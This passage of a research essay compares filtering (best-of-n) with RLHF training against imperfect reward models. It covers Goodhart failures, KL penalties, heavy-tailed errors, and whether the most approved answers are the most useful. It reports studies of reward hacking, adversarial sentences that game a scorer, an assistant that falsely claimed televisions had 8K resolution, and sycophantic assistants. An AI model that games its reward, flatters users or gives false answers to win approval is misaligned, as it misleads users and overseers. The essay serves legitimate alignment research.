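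Performance did get worse on some groups of tasks. In one group involving contact with people, where the simulator overestimated how strongly the robot's arm would respond, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, a difference of six attempts out of 50. Khattar and colleagues selected this group after seeing the results, but a similar fall, from 77% to 64%, remained when they raised the number of attempts to 90. The average predicted score also fell over the same range, so the example doesn't show a score that rises while true value falls. The predicted score can fall because the robot's earlier movements affect which situations it ends up in.

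The results of a task that required the robot to place a frying pan come closer to an extremal Goodhart failure. As the number of proposals grew from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the selected movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the faulty simulator, though it eventually did so every time with the accurate one.

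The most direct evidence comes from a comparison on saved decisions, which used the same situations and proposals for every n. Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the one with the best progress score. The chosen movement was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions with n = 5 proposals and in 161 with n = 75. A larger batch contains more movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, and a filter that relies on the same simulator can't remove them.

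Khattar and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by Bakshi and Bose in which a reward learned from human preferences replaced the simulator. Bakshi and Bose found that best-of-n with this reward can do worse than taking a single action. However, robots choose again every few steps, and one bad movement can spoil everything after it, which is not a problem for a chatbot that filters one answer to one question.

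### Faults too rare for the experiments to find

The number of samples limits what each of these experiments could detect. Suppose a reward model is sound except that the 0.1% of outputs it scores highest are useless. Best-of-n would return one of those outputs in about 3% of cases at n = 32, the limit of the PPE collection, 7% at n = 75, 23% at n = 256, and practically all cases at n = 10,000. The PPE survey would probably have missed such a fault, but Yano and colleagues' pools of 10,000 answers could reveal it.

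The curves in some of the toy models also start to fall only at larger n than most of these experiments tested. For example, a curve that is still rising at n = 256 is compatible with the discs of radius 4 and 5.

A fault too rare to show up at n = 32 is also too rare to do much harm to a developer who draws only 32 samples. But a developer who plans to draw 10,000 can't rely on a curve that stops at n = 32, or on a good average accuracy, to rule out such faults.

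*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves the point about average accuracy for a worst case. The proof uses an answer that the base model gives with probability at least 3/n, so a batch of n includes it about 95% of the time. Best-of-n then falls short of a better policy by an amount at least proportional to the reward model's typical error times √n. The square root appears because an error on a rare answer hardly affects the average. If a reward model overrates 3% of answers by 0.5 and scores the rest perfectly, its root-mean-square error is 0.087. If it overrates only 0.03% of answers, it can overrate them by 5 and have the same average error. A batch of 100 would be likely to include an overrated answer in the first case, and a batch of 10,000 in the second.

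### One falling curve, several possible causes

When true value falls as n rises, the calibration curve must turn down somewhere, but its shape isn't enough to identify the cause. A peak at a small n could come from heavy-tailed errors, from more erratic scores for bad answers, or from a group of wrong answers that the reward model scores especially highly. If usefulness is a matter of degree, a trade-off between the score and some neglected quality could produce the same curve. The cause is known only in the experiments where faults were introduced deliberately.

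*Whether or Where?* recommends plotting how quickly very high scores become rare among incorrect answers. With enough answers per question, this could narrow down the causes by separating heavy tails from light ones. The researchers did not attempt it for the PPE collection because 32 answers per prompt are too few. They did test whether the spread of the top scores predicted which pairings would benefit from a smaller n, and it did not. Their theory implies this result, since the spread of all scores together doesn't show whether the highest ones belong to correct or incorrect answers.

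In the preprint *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report indirect evidence that the tails still matter. They prove that light-tailed scores favour hard selection and heavy-tailed scores favour more cautious selection, and they built a method that adjusts to the tail. It did better than methods with a fixed degree of caution on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and tests of human preference. This advantage would be expected if hard selection helps with some combinations of base model and reward model and does harm with others. But the method may work for other reasons, so its success does not establish that heavy tails caused the failures in other studies.

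All of these experiments also measure something narrower than usefulness. A gold reward model is another imperfect score. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a program that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain. The patient who asked about two medicines needs an answer that is true, complete and clear enough to act on, and none of these checks would establish that.

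## Is filtering safer than training against the same score?

The base model stayed the same in all of these experiments, so any decline came from selection alone. The experiments don't show whether a developer who wants higher-scoring answers should filter a model or train it. Davidad preferred filtering because it doesn't change the process that writes the text. In the comments on Buck Shlegeris's post, Jenner described how changing that process could do harm. He treated the computation inside a model as a causal graph and changing the weights as an intervention on that graph. If somewhat separate mechanisms produce true answers and highly rated answers, RLHF could strengthen the mechanism for high ratings without strengthening the one for truth. Jenner didn't expect two cleanly separable circuits, but he found the general idea plausible, and he saw no comparable problem with filtering.

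There is a little evidence that training changes a model in an unusual way when it goes wrong. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the main directions in which a model's parameters moved during training on mathematical reasoning. These directions changed much more when the model learned to exploit a shortcut than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the exploitation. But we can't tell from the direction of a parameter update which mechanism inside the model grew, so this supports Jenner's picture only loosely.

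### A model made of three submodules

The toy model that Marks, Neyman and Thomas built from submodules puts numbers on this idea. Submodule A tries to make text both true and persuasive, B tries to make it true, and C tries to make it persuasive. For each output, the submodules draw random strengths a, b and c from normal distributions with means μA, μB and μC and standard deviations σA, σB and σC. The weights wA, wB and wC add up to 1 and set how much each submodule contributes. An output's truth T and persuasiveness P are

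T = wA·a + wB·b and P = wA·a + wC·c.

The developer wants truth but can measure only persuasiveness. Among outputs with persuasiveness p, average truth is

E[T | P = p] = wAμA + wBμB + (p − wAμA − wCμC) / (1 + (wCσC/(wAσA))²).

The first two terms are the average truth of an unfiltered output. The fraction is the amount by which p exceeds average persuasiveness, multiplied by the share of the variance in persuasiveness that comes from A. Only that share raises expected truth, because A is the only submodule that adds to both qualities.

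Suppose every weight is 1/3 and every standard deviation is 1, with means of 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Outputs then have an average truth of 0.67 and an average persuasiveness of 1. Half of the variance in persuasiveness comes from A, so outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 have an average truth of 0.67 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.17. About 1 sample in 59 has a persuasiveness of 2 or more.

Now suppose training can change only the weights. Persuasiveness is highest when C has all the weight, which gives an average persuasiveness of 2 and no truth.

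| | Persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 on average | 0.67 |
| Filtered outputs | 2 | 1.17 |
| Trained model | 2 on average | 0 |

Filtering and training reach the same persuasiveness here, but filtering improves truth and training destroys it.

The ranking reverses if we swap the means, so that A has a mean persuasiveness of 2 and C has 1. Training then gives all the weight to A, and the outputs have an average truth of 2, while filtering for a persuasiveness of 2 gives only 1.5. The example therefore shows that training is riskier than filtering, but not necessarily worse. Training fully adopts whichever route raises the score fastest, which may or may not be the honest one.

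The number of samples that filtering needs also grows quickly. Marks estimated that matching the trained model takes very roughly exp(μC²) samples. If C's mean were 4 instead of 2, only about 1 output in 2.7 million would be as persuasive as the trained model's average output.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, traced the result to a limit on what the toy model can do. Among the filtered outputs, a averages 2.5 instead of 1 and c averages 3.5 instead of 2, because the filter selects cases where A and C both happened to do unusually well. Training in this example can't make either submodule better and can only move weight between them, so more persuasion from C means less from A. Marks described the limit slightly differently: even with arbitrary weights, the model could produce only sums of three fixed normal distributions, and the filtered outputs don't have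 such a distribution.

Both of them were uneasy about assuming that capabilities compete in this way. Christiano pointed out that this assumption leads directly to the conclusion that training trades truth against persuasion while filtering can improve both. A real network can change its submodules as well as their weights, but nobody in the exchange claimed to know how far that lets it avoid the trade-off.

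### What training with a KL penalty aims for

Shlegeris's reply to davidad concerned a different kind of training, in which the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty, τ times the KL divergence from the base model. If the base model writes output y with probability π₀(y), the best possible result is a model that writes it with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(U/τ) over the base model's outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any other model falls short of the maximum by exactly τ times its KL divergence from this one. The exponential is the "Boltzmann factor" in Shlegeris's comment. An extra point of score multiplies an output's odds by exp(1/τ), so a weak penalty (a small τ) favours high scores strongly. Chan described the same result as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior.

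In the submodule example, suppose a developer sets τ to 0.22, which brings average persuasiveness to 2. The formula then raises the averages of a and c by 1.5 each, to 2.5 and 3.5, just as the filter did, and average truth is again 1.17. A network flexible enough to reach this optimum would do no worse than filtering.

The agreement isn't an accident of the numbers. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a preprint from Apple, prove that the change in any quantity under this ideal training equals its covariance, over the base model's outputs, with the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. The same holds for filters, which use other factors:

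| Method | Factor on the probability of an output |
|---|---|
| Threshold filter keeping a fraction q | 1/q above the threshold, 0 below |
| Best-of-n | n·uⁿ⁻¹ at quantile u |
| Ideal training with a KL penalty | exp(U/τ)/Z at score U |

All of these factors depend only on the score. They change how often each score occurs but not what the outputs with that score are like, so the calibration curve Q is the same as in the base model. The shape of Q determines whether more pressure can do harm under all three methods. Davidad's claim that filtering preserves the correlations in the base model's text is therefore also true of ideal training, as Shlegeris suspected.

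Soft best-of-n can produce the ideal model's outputs without any training. This milder form of selection, which did better than best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draws n samples and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(U/τ). With enough samples, its outputs follow the formula above.

Davidad had thought the KL penalty in RLHF only kept each training step small. When he learned that it also keeps the model close to the base model, he felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much". He accepted that a model that always clears a threshold while staying as close as possible to the base model would be equivalent to a filter. But he expected gradient descent to make the model collapse onto a few answers before the penalty took effect. Chan replied that the developer should then use a stronger penalty.

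Real training seems to fall far short of the ideal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to that limit, while models trained with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it. The test didn't measure harm, but it does mean that the formula can't be used to show that the trained models people use are safe, because their outputs don't follow it.

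### What it costs to break a correlation

Jenner's example of two correlated normal variables helps show what the penalty can and can't prevent. With the numbers from the earlier normal example, including its correlation of 0.8, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 on the proxy and 2.59 on the goal. Jenner's alternative was to change the distribution until a typical draw's proxy value is at the old 99.9th percentile, 3.09.

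There are many ways to do that. If the goal's mean moves up with the proxy's, by 0.8 × 3.09, it reaches 2.47, nearly as good as filtering. The KL divergence of this change is 3.09²/2, or 4.8 nats. If only the proxy's mean moves, the goal stays at 0. The divergence is then

3.09² / (2 × (1 − 0.8²)) = 13.3 nats.

Breaking the correlation takes nearly three times as much optimization as keeping it, because a high proxy value with a mediocre goal value is rare in the original distribution. At a correlation of 0.99, breaking it would take 50 times as much optimization as keeping it.

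So a KL penalty pushes training towards changes that keep the correlation, and the push is strongest where the proxy is good. It offers less protection if the penalty is weak, or if gradient descent finds a change with a larger KL penalty easier to make than one with a smaller penalty. Jenner was uncertain which of these changes RLHF makes, and the mathematics of the ideal model doesn't settle the question.

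### One false score among a million sentences

Chan's example, with its million ordinary sentences scoring from 0 to 100 and one adversarial sentence scoring 100,000, reveals a real difference between the ideal methods. A threshold filter set at 99 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 times, and best-of-n returns it with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

That is 0.01% for 100 samples and 1% for 10,000.

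Under ideal training with a KL penalty, the adversarial sentence gets a factor of exp(100,000/τ), while no ordinary sentence gets more than exp(100/τ).

| Penalty, τ | Chance of the adversarial sentence | Average score when the sentence is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 50.1 |
| 7,200 | 52% | 50.1 |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |
| 10 | practically 100% | 90.0 |

To raise the ordinary sentences' average score from 50 to 90, the developer has to lower τ to about 10. But long before that, when the ordinary sentences have improved by only a fifth of a point, the model already produces little except the adversarial sentence. As Chan warned, no setting improves the ordinary sentences much without causing this failure.

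Training goes wrong here because the false score is so large. The size of that score makes no difference to a filter, and a developer can keep it from affecting training too. If she caps all scores at 100, the ordinary sentences still average 90 at a τ of 10, and the adversarial sentence appears about once in 100,000 outputs. Chan mentioned such clipping as an exception to his argument. Training on a pass or fail at 99, with a weak penalty, would produce nearly the same distribution as the threshold filter.

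An actual training run also has to sample the sentence before it can reinforce it. A run that drew 100,000 outputs from the base model would have less than a 10% chance of doing so. But sampling the sentence has more lasting effects in training than in filtering, where an unlucky batch spoils only one answer. Once a training run samples the sentence and gives it a score of 100,000, the update will make the sentence more likely in every later answer.

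### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A single absurd score is the extreme case of a more general problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. In the formula for ideal training, Z is then infinite however strong the penalty is, so there is no optimum.

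In their construction, the model behaves like the base model nearly all the time but very occasionally writes an output with an enormous error. Suppose the errors follow the earlier example's Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and true values lie between 0 and 1.

| Errors the model seeks out | How often it writes such an output | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
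| Above 100 | 1 time in 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 time in 63,000 | 24 | 0.0005 nats |

The model with the bigger rise in score is also closer to the base model. The average true value does not change noticeably in either row, because at least 99% of the outputs are the same as before. The penalty fails in that it permits a huge increase in the score with no increase in usefulness. Kwa and Thomas called this outcome catastrophic in their earlier work on threshold filters, which fail under almost the same condition.

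The theorem is about which models exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome of a real run depends on how training proceeds. They add that a run with a fixed KL penalty might well move far from the base model instead and make the model more useful. They are more worried about a common variant that holds the KL divergence near a target, because the model can then raise its score with little added divergence by making rare errors more severe.

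If errors are light-tailed, a model can't have a much higher average score than the base model while staying close to it. For example, if scores are normally distributed, raising their average by m standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats from the base model. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average true value without limit.

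Penalising the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence could help with heavy tails. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Huang and colleagues showed that this gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. The χ² divergence averages the squared relative change in each output's probability, where KL uses a logarithm, so it grows much more when a model greatly raises the probability of a very rare output. For the models in the table, the χ² divergence is about 90 and 230 million, so it rises steeply as the KL divergence approaches zero.

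This matters only if reward models have heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues didn't find them. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats from that model and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so heavy tails could still exist.

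This result is puzzling because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause overoptimization, yet experimenters have seen it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on an answer's true value, because the features that fool a reward model also make the answer worse. If so, ideal training and filtering share this cause of overoptimization.

### Filtering and training against the same reward model

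In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied both methods to the same proxy reward models and judged the results with the same gold model. They trained with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The gain in gold score again depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence, but it followed a different formula from the one for best-of-n:

gain = d(α − β log d),

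with its own fitted constants. By this formula, the gain peaks and then returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

At equal KL divergence, training therefore appears to help and harm more slowly than best-of-n, but this doesn't show that it is safer. Some of the KL divergence from training comes from changes unrelated to the score, so a model trained to 10 nats may have optimised the score less than best-of-n has at the same distance. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing methods.

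When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two curves were much more alike. Trained models at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but their gold score peaked higher than that of best-of-n. This is the best direct evidence on the dispute, and it gives little support to the view that training is much worse than filtering at the same score. But it doesn't address davidad's main worry, which was about the judge's own mistakes.

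A KL penalty gave no protection in these runs. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, and otherwise worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Still, it counts against relying on Shlegeris's formula, under which the penalty should have kept the model on the best path.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a later MIT preprint by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), compares filtering with the ideal version of training. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts with proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n to each pool of answers, separately reweighted the pool by the Boltzmann factor, and judged both results with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Under both methods, the highest gold score grew with the square root of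 the logarithm of the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy. This relationship fit both methods almost equally well. They trained no language model against the proxies, so the test supports the theoretical similarity between the methods but doesn't show how PPO would behave.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, another preprint, works through a case small enough to calculate by hand. A model has five possible outputs, and the proxy gives its highest scores to two rare, poor ones. An average output has a true value of 0.31. With more pressure, the true value peaks at about 0.68 under best-of-n and 0.67 under Boltzmann reweighting, then falls under both. One can use Wahi's figures to compare the methods at the same average proxy score:

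| Average proxy score | True value, best-of-n | True value, Boltzmann reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.776 | 0.680 (n = 8) | 0.666 |
| 0.923 | 0.395 (n = 51) | 0.398 |

The small differences arise because the two methods reach the same average with different mixtures of scores. Both have lost more than 40% of their peak value by the second row, and neither had to change how the model works.

A small KL divergence doesn't rule out harm in practice either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy score rose while its correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. Over the whole run, its answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45. If that figure was per token, as is often the case in training software, a 500-token answer could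 have been some 3 or 4 nats from the base model. The model wasn't compared with a filtered one, so the result doesn't show whether filtering on the same score would have done better.

### What "equal pressure" has to mean

Jenner objected to davidad that a fair comparison requires filtering and training to reach the same proxy score. Matching them on number of samples or KL divergence would be worse. Sample counts mean little because a training run uses its samples once to improve every later answer, while a filter needs new samples for each answer. Equal KL divergence favours whichever method has more divergence that doesn't raise the proxy score.

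KL also doesn't measure whether a model has moved towards or away from the outputs that the proxy overrates, as another of Wahi's examples shows. Three outputs are equally likely under the base model and equally worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1 and the others 0. A model that shifts probability away from the overrated output can be 0.28 nats from the base model and exploit the proxy less than the base model does, while one that shifts a little probability towards it can be only 0.013 nats away and exploit the proxy more.

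Even comparing methods at the same average score can mislead when a few scores are enormous. In Chan's example, the threshold filter's outputs average 109.5 because the adversarial sentence appears once in 10,000 outputs. Ideal training with a KL penalty can reach the same average by returning the adversarial sentence once in 1,700 outputs while the ordinary sentences still average 50. At the same "pressure", the developer would get a hundredfold improvement in selectivity from the filter but almost no improvement from training.

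Percentiles avoid this problem, and Jenner's normal example already used one. A developer could score the trained model's outputs, look up where each score falls among the base model's outputs, and compare true values at the same percentile. If the trained model's answers at the 99th percentile are less useful than the base model's, the base model's calibration curve can't explain the gap, so training must have changed what a high score indicates, which is what davidad meant by causal Goodhart. If there is no gap, an equally strong filter would also have done any harm that training did.

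Gao and colleagues came close to this test by matching average scores, and found the methods roughly alike. The test becomes impossible once a trained model's outputs score higher than any the base model produces in a feasible number of samples. A developer must then choose between the trained model and filtered outputs with lower scores.

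## Can the most approved answers also be the most useful?

Gao and colleagues' comparison did not settle whether selecting for human approval is itself safe. In the comments on Buck Shlegeris's post, davidad had argued that such selection would not cause extremal failure, because he thought the feasible combinations of approval and usefulness formed roughly a rectangle.

A chart could show every possible answer to the patient's question as a dot, with approval increasing from left to right and usefulness from bottom to top. If the dots fill a rectangle, the most approved answers lie along the right-hand edge and range from useless to excellent. If a sloping edge cuts off the top right corner, the most useful answers lie to the left of the most approved ones, and no answer is both the most approved and the most useful.

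Davidad's rectangle has dots in the bottom right corner too, and for a filter that corner matters at least as much as the top right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines two properties that correspond to these corners. Its prover is a model trained to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, can check. "Completeness" means the prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, which requires dots in the top right corner. "Soundness" means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write, which requires the bottom right corner to be empty.

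Davidad's rectangle leaves room for completeness but rules out soundness, because its bottom right corner contains answers that are fully approved but useless. If that corner were empty, the region would no longer be a rectangle, and a filter that accepted only the most approved answers could never return a useless one, whichever base model wrote them. One would expect a rectangle from a poor judge, who can fully approve an answer however useful or useless it is.

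### Existence and frequency

When both corners contain answers, the result of filtering depends on how often the base model writes each kind. Consider two pools of 10,000 answers, sorted into five levels of approval:

| Approval level | Answers in each pool | Useful answers, pool A | Useful answers, pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | 900 | 540 | 540 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
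| 2 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 600 | 600 |

Both pools contain useful and useless answers at every level, so their feasible regions are identical rectangles. They differ in only 60 of their 10,000 answers. But strict filters give opposite results:

| Method | Chance of a useful answer, pool A | Chance of a useful answer, pool B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 39% | 38.5% |
| Threshold filter, top 10% | 61% | 55% |
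| Best of 10 | 57% | 52% |
| Best of 100 | 66% | 28% |
| Threshold filter, top 1% | 70% | 10% |

In pool B, usefulness rises with approval up to level 4, where 60% of answers are useful, and then drops abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime. A random sample of 200 answers from either pool would include about two from the highest level, too few to tell the pools apart. Checking 20 answers from the highest level would almost certainly be enough, since about 14 would be useful in pool A and about 2 in pool B.

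For a language model, the feasible region is even less informative than this example suggests. Chan noted in the same comments, as a "super pedantic" point, that a model gives every possible next word a probability above zero unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones. Without that cutoff, every model can produce every text, so the feasible region depends only on the judge and on which texts could exist, and is the same for a good base model and a bad one. Filtered outputs can still differ greatly between models. For example, one reward model improved the selection of programs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct but worsened it for programs written by Claude 3 Haiku.

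Good answers at the top do help a developer who has a second, better judge. If a careful reviewer read 20 of the 100 most approved answers in pool B, she would find at least one useful answer about 90% of the time. With a sloping edge, she would have to look for the best answers among less approved ones.

### What could make the edge slope

Davidad made an exception for truths that people can't be convinced of, and these are one possible reason the most approved answers aren't the most useful. When a question involves such a truth, the best answer can't be among the most approved. He expected the loss to be small enough to accept in near-term help with alignment research, but not in a system that decides the whole future.

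The distinction is reasonable. A researcher who gets a second-best suggestion can test it, drop it and ask again, while people who have handed over every decision may have no way to correct a mistake. But davidad gave no estimate of how common such truths are, and they may be concentrated where they matter most. For example, being told that a research plan can't work could be the most useful answer a researcher ever gets and one of the hardest to accept.

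Another possible cause is that raters prefer simple answers, as Jenner suggests. Suppose 90 of 100 raters would approve the best correct answer to the patient's question, which includes three conditions, while 95 would approve a flat "yes, that's fine," which is false. If a single rater approves or rejects each draft, both answers can get the top mark, so the region is a rectangle. If the score is the number of raters who approve, only the false answer can reach 95, so the edge slopes.

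The shape of the region therefore depends partly on how finely the score distinguishes between answers. A reward model usually gives each answer a number with many decimal places, so answers will rarely tie for the highest score. The highest-scoring text is very unlikely to also be the most useful one that anyone could write. Davidad's claim is much more plausible if "maximally approved" means approved to within some margin of the maximum. But then the strength of the filter matters again, because a strict enough filter will distinguish between answers inside that margin. In the example, the correct answer can pass a filter that requires 90 approvals but not one that requires 95.

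Limits on length could also keep the most approved answers from being the most useful, though they don't always. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth that re-examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, gives an example of each case. In one, the true value is x + y, the sum of two equally valuable qualities, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The true value is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both 3.32. A proxy that counts only x is highest when x is 4.25 and y is zero, where the true value is only 4.25. In the other example, x + y can't exceed 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Resources are scarce here too, but giving everything to y maximises both the proxy and the true value.

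Neth proposes a condition, Minimal Balance, that separates the two cases. It holds if every best possible outcome has more than the minimum of at least one quality that the proxy ignores. If it holds and resources are scarce in the way the model assumes, no outcome that maximises the proxy can also be the best one. Suppose the answer to the patient is limited to 100 words, and the best version spends some of them on a warning about her kidneys. If raters give no credit for the warning and would reward any other use of those words, the most approved version will leave the warning out.

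Even when the edge slopes, the most approved answer may be better than an ordinary one. In Neth's first example, someone who starts with 3 of each quality loses 1.75 by maximising the proxy, while someone who starts with 2 of each gains 0.25. Davidad's concession requires only that the loss be small compared with the best possible answer, which can be true with a sloping edge.

The rater's time is limited too. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained the prover only to be correct, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. The contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately. Training the prover to be checkable as well kept its solutions readable, but made them correct less often than training for correctness alone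 did. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", and it looks like a gradual trade-off between being correct and being easy to check.

However, some of that slope may come from the training method. In the preprint *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were correct on 56.9% of test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own. A single model trained for both correctness and checkability, as in the earlier method, was correct on only 22.3%.

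This suggests that a correct solution can be made easier to check without becoming wrong. It doesn't establish that people would approve of the rewritten solutions, because Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers and judged legibility from sample outputs. They also note that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result.

### Three judges and three regions

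The shape of the region also depends on which of davidad's three judges approves the answers: a learned reward model, a rater's quick click, or a research group with unlimited time. Changing the judge changes how much approval each answer gets, which moves its dot left or right on the chart. When the reward model is the judge, the bottom right corner includes texts that no person would approve, such as Chan's adversarial sentence. When a rater judges with a quick click, those texts move left, but impressive fabrications stay on the right because the rater has no time to check them. A research group could look up the facts, so most fabrications would move left as well. As the judge improves, the bottom right corner empties, which makes the region less rectangular and filtering safer.

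Better judges should also add answers to the top right corner. A difficult but correct answer may fail to convince a rater in 45 seconds yet convince a group that spends a week on it. Slopes caused by raters' haste or taste for simplicity should therefore become shallower, and any remaining slope should come mainly from truths that even a patient group would reject. If one defines usefulness as the group's verdict, those truths count as useless. This makes the rectangle easier to defend, but only because the definition excludes the difficult cases.

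People who have seen the consequences of an answer could also judge it. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems, argues that informed and considered judgements, and perhaps those made in hindsight, are better than immediate ones. For example, many people report watching more television than they endorse afterwards. The paper suggests showing users a summary of their past month and asking them to reflect before they rate it.

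Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this difference with a simulated shopping assistant. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them did, while a model trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase truthfully said that none did. Their scoring gives −1 for buying an unsuitable television and 0 for buying nothing, so the honest answer scores higher even though it disappoints the customer.

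On the chart for immediate satisfaction, the false answer can lie to the right of every honest one, so the edge slopes for this question. On a chart of satisfaction after the customer has unpacked the television, the false answer lies far to the left. In a marketplace experiment that Liang and colleagues ran with one of their models, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero, but training on hindsight ratings raised both. They explain that an immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the assistant's answer can distort, while a hindsight rating depends on what happened. The training ratings came from another language model playing the customer, and the experiments changed the assistant's weights instead of filtering its outputs. The experiments therefore illustrate how the region depends on the judge but don't measure its shape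 for human raters.

Hindsight also works less well when harm is rare. If the patient's two medicines cause a dangerous reaction in 1 person in 1,000, the other 999 will look back on "yes, that's fine" as a good answer. Those satisfied patients could not detect the risk from their own experience, though a research group could find it in medical records.

### What would count for or against a near-rectangle

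Someone could test davidad's claim with questions that have known answers. For each question, some skilled writers would make the correct answer as convincing as they could, and others would do the same for a wrong one. If raters approved of the best correct version at least as much as the best wrong one on nearly every question, the top right corner would contain the answers davidad expected. If raters kept preferring the wrong version on certain kinds of question, even after many attempts to improve the correct one, the edge would probably slope for those questions. One convincing correct answer is enough to show that such answers exist, but even many failures may only mean that the writers weren't good enough.

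Two studies show how results could point in different directions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that a model was better than human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong quiz answers, as one would expect if both right-hand corners contain answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training which made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. That would fit a sloping edge, but it would also fit a rectangle in which a model can produce persuasive falsehoods more easily than persuasive truths.

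Predicting what a filter will return also requires measuring the share of useful answers among the highest-scoring ones. Kirchner and colleagues measured something close to this. They used batches with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and recorded how often the verifier gave its highest score to a correct one. Verifiers from later rounds of training did better. Fixing the proportions tests the verifier separately from the base model's tendency to be right. To learn how a particular filter will perform, a developer also has to test it on answers in the proportions the base model produces, because a verifier that rarely accepts a bad answer can still pass mostly bad answers if good ones are rare enough.

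## What do human ratings show about approval and usefulness?

Selecting a language model's outputs for approval has had different effects on their truth in different experiments. In one, filtering reduced some kinds of flattery. In another, it made political arguments more persuasive and slightly less accurate. In a third, selecting for persuasive arguments misled the judge when only one side argued but helped when both sides did. Researchers have also trained models on approval and found larger effects, but these are weaker evidence about filtering because changing the model may have caused them.

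### Filtering and flattery

Sycophancy is unwanted behaviour that tends to win a user's approval, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, one assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

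Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback, so the researchers examined what that feedback rewards. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The pairs came from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better answer. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted people's choices for 71% of the pairs held back for testing. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of approval. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

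Approval in these data therefore depends on both truth and flattery, which makes it an imperfect proxy for usefulness over the ordinary range of answers. These ratings don't show what the most approved answers are like.

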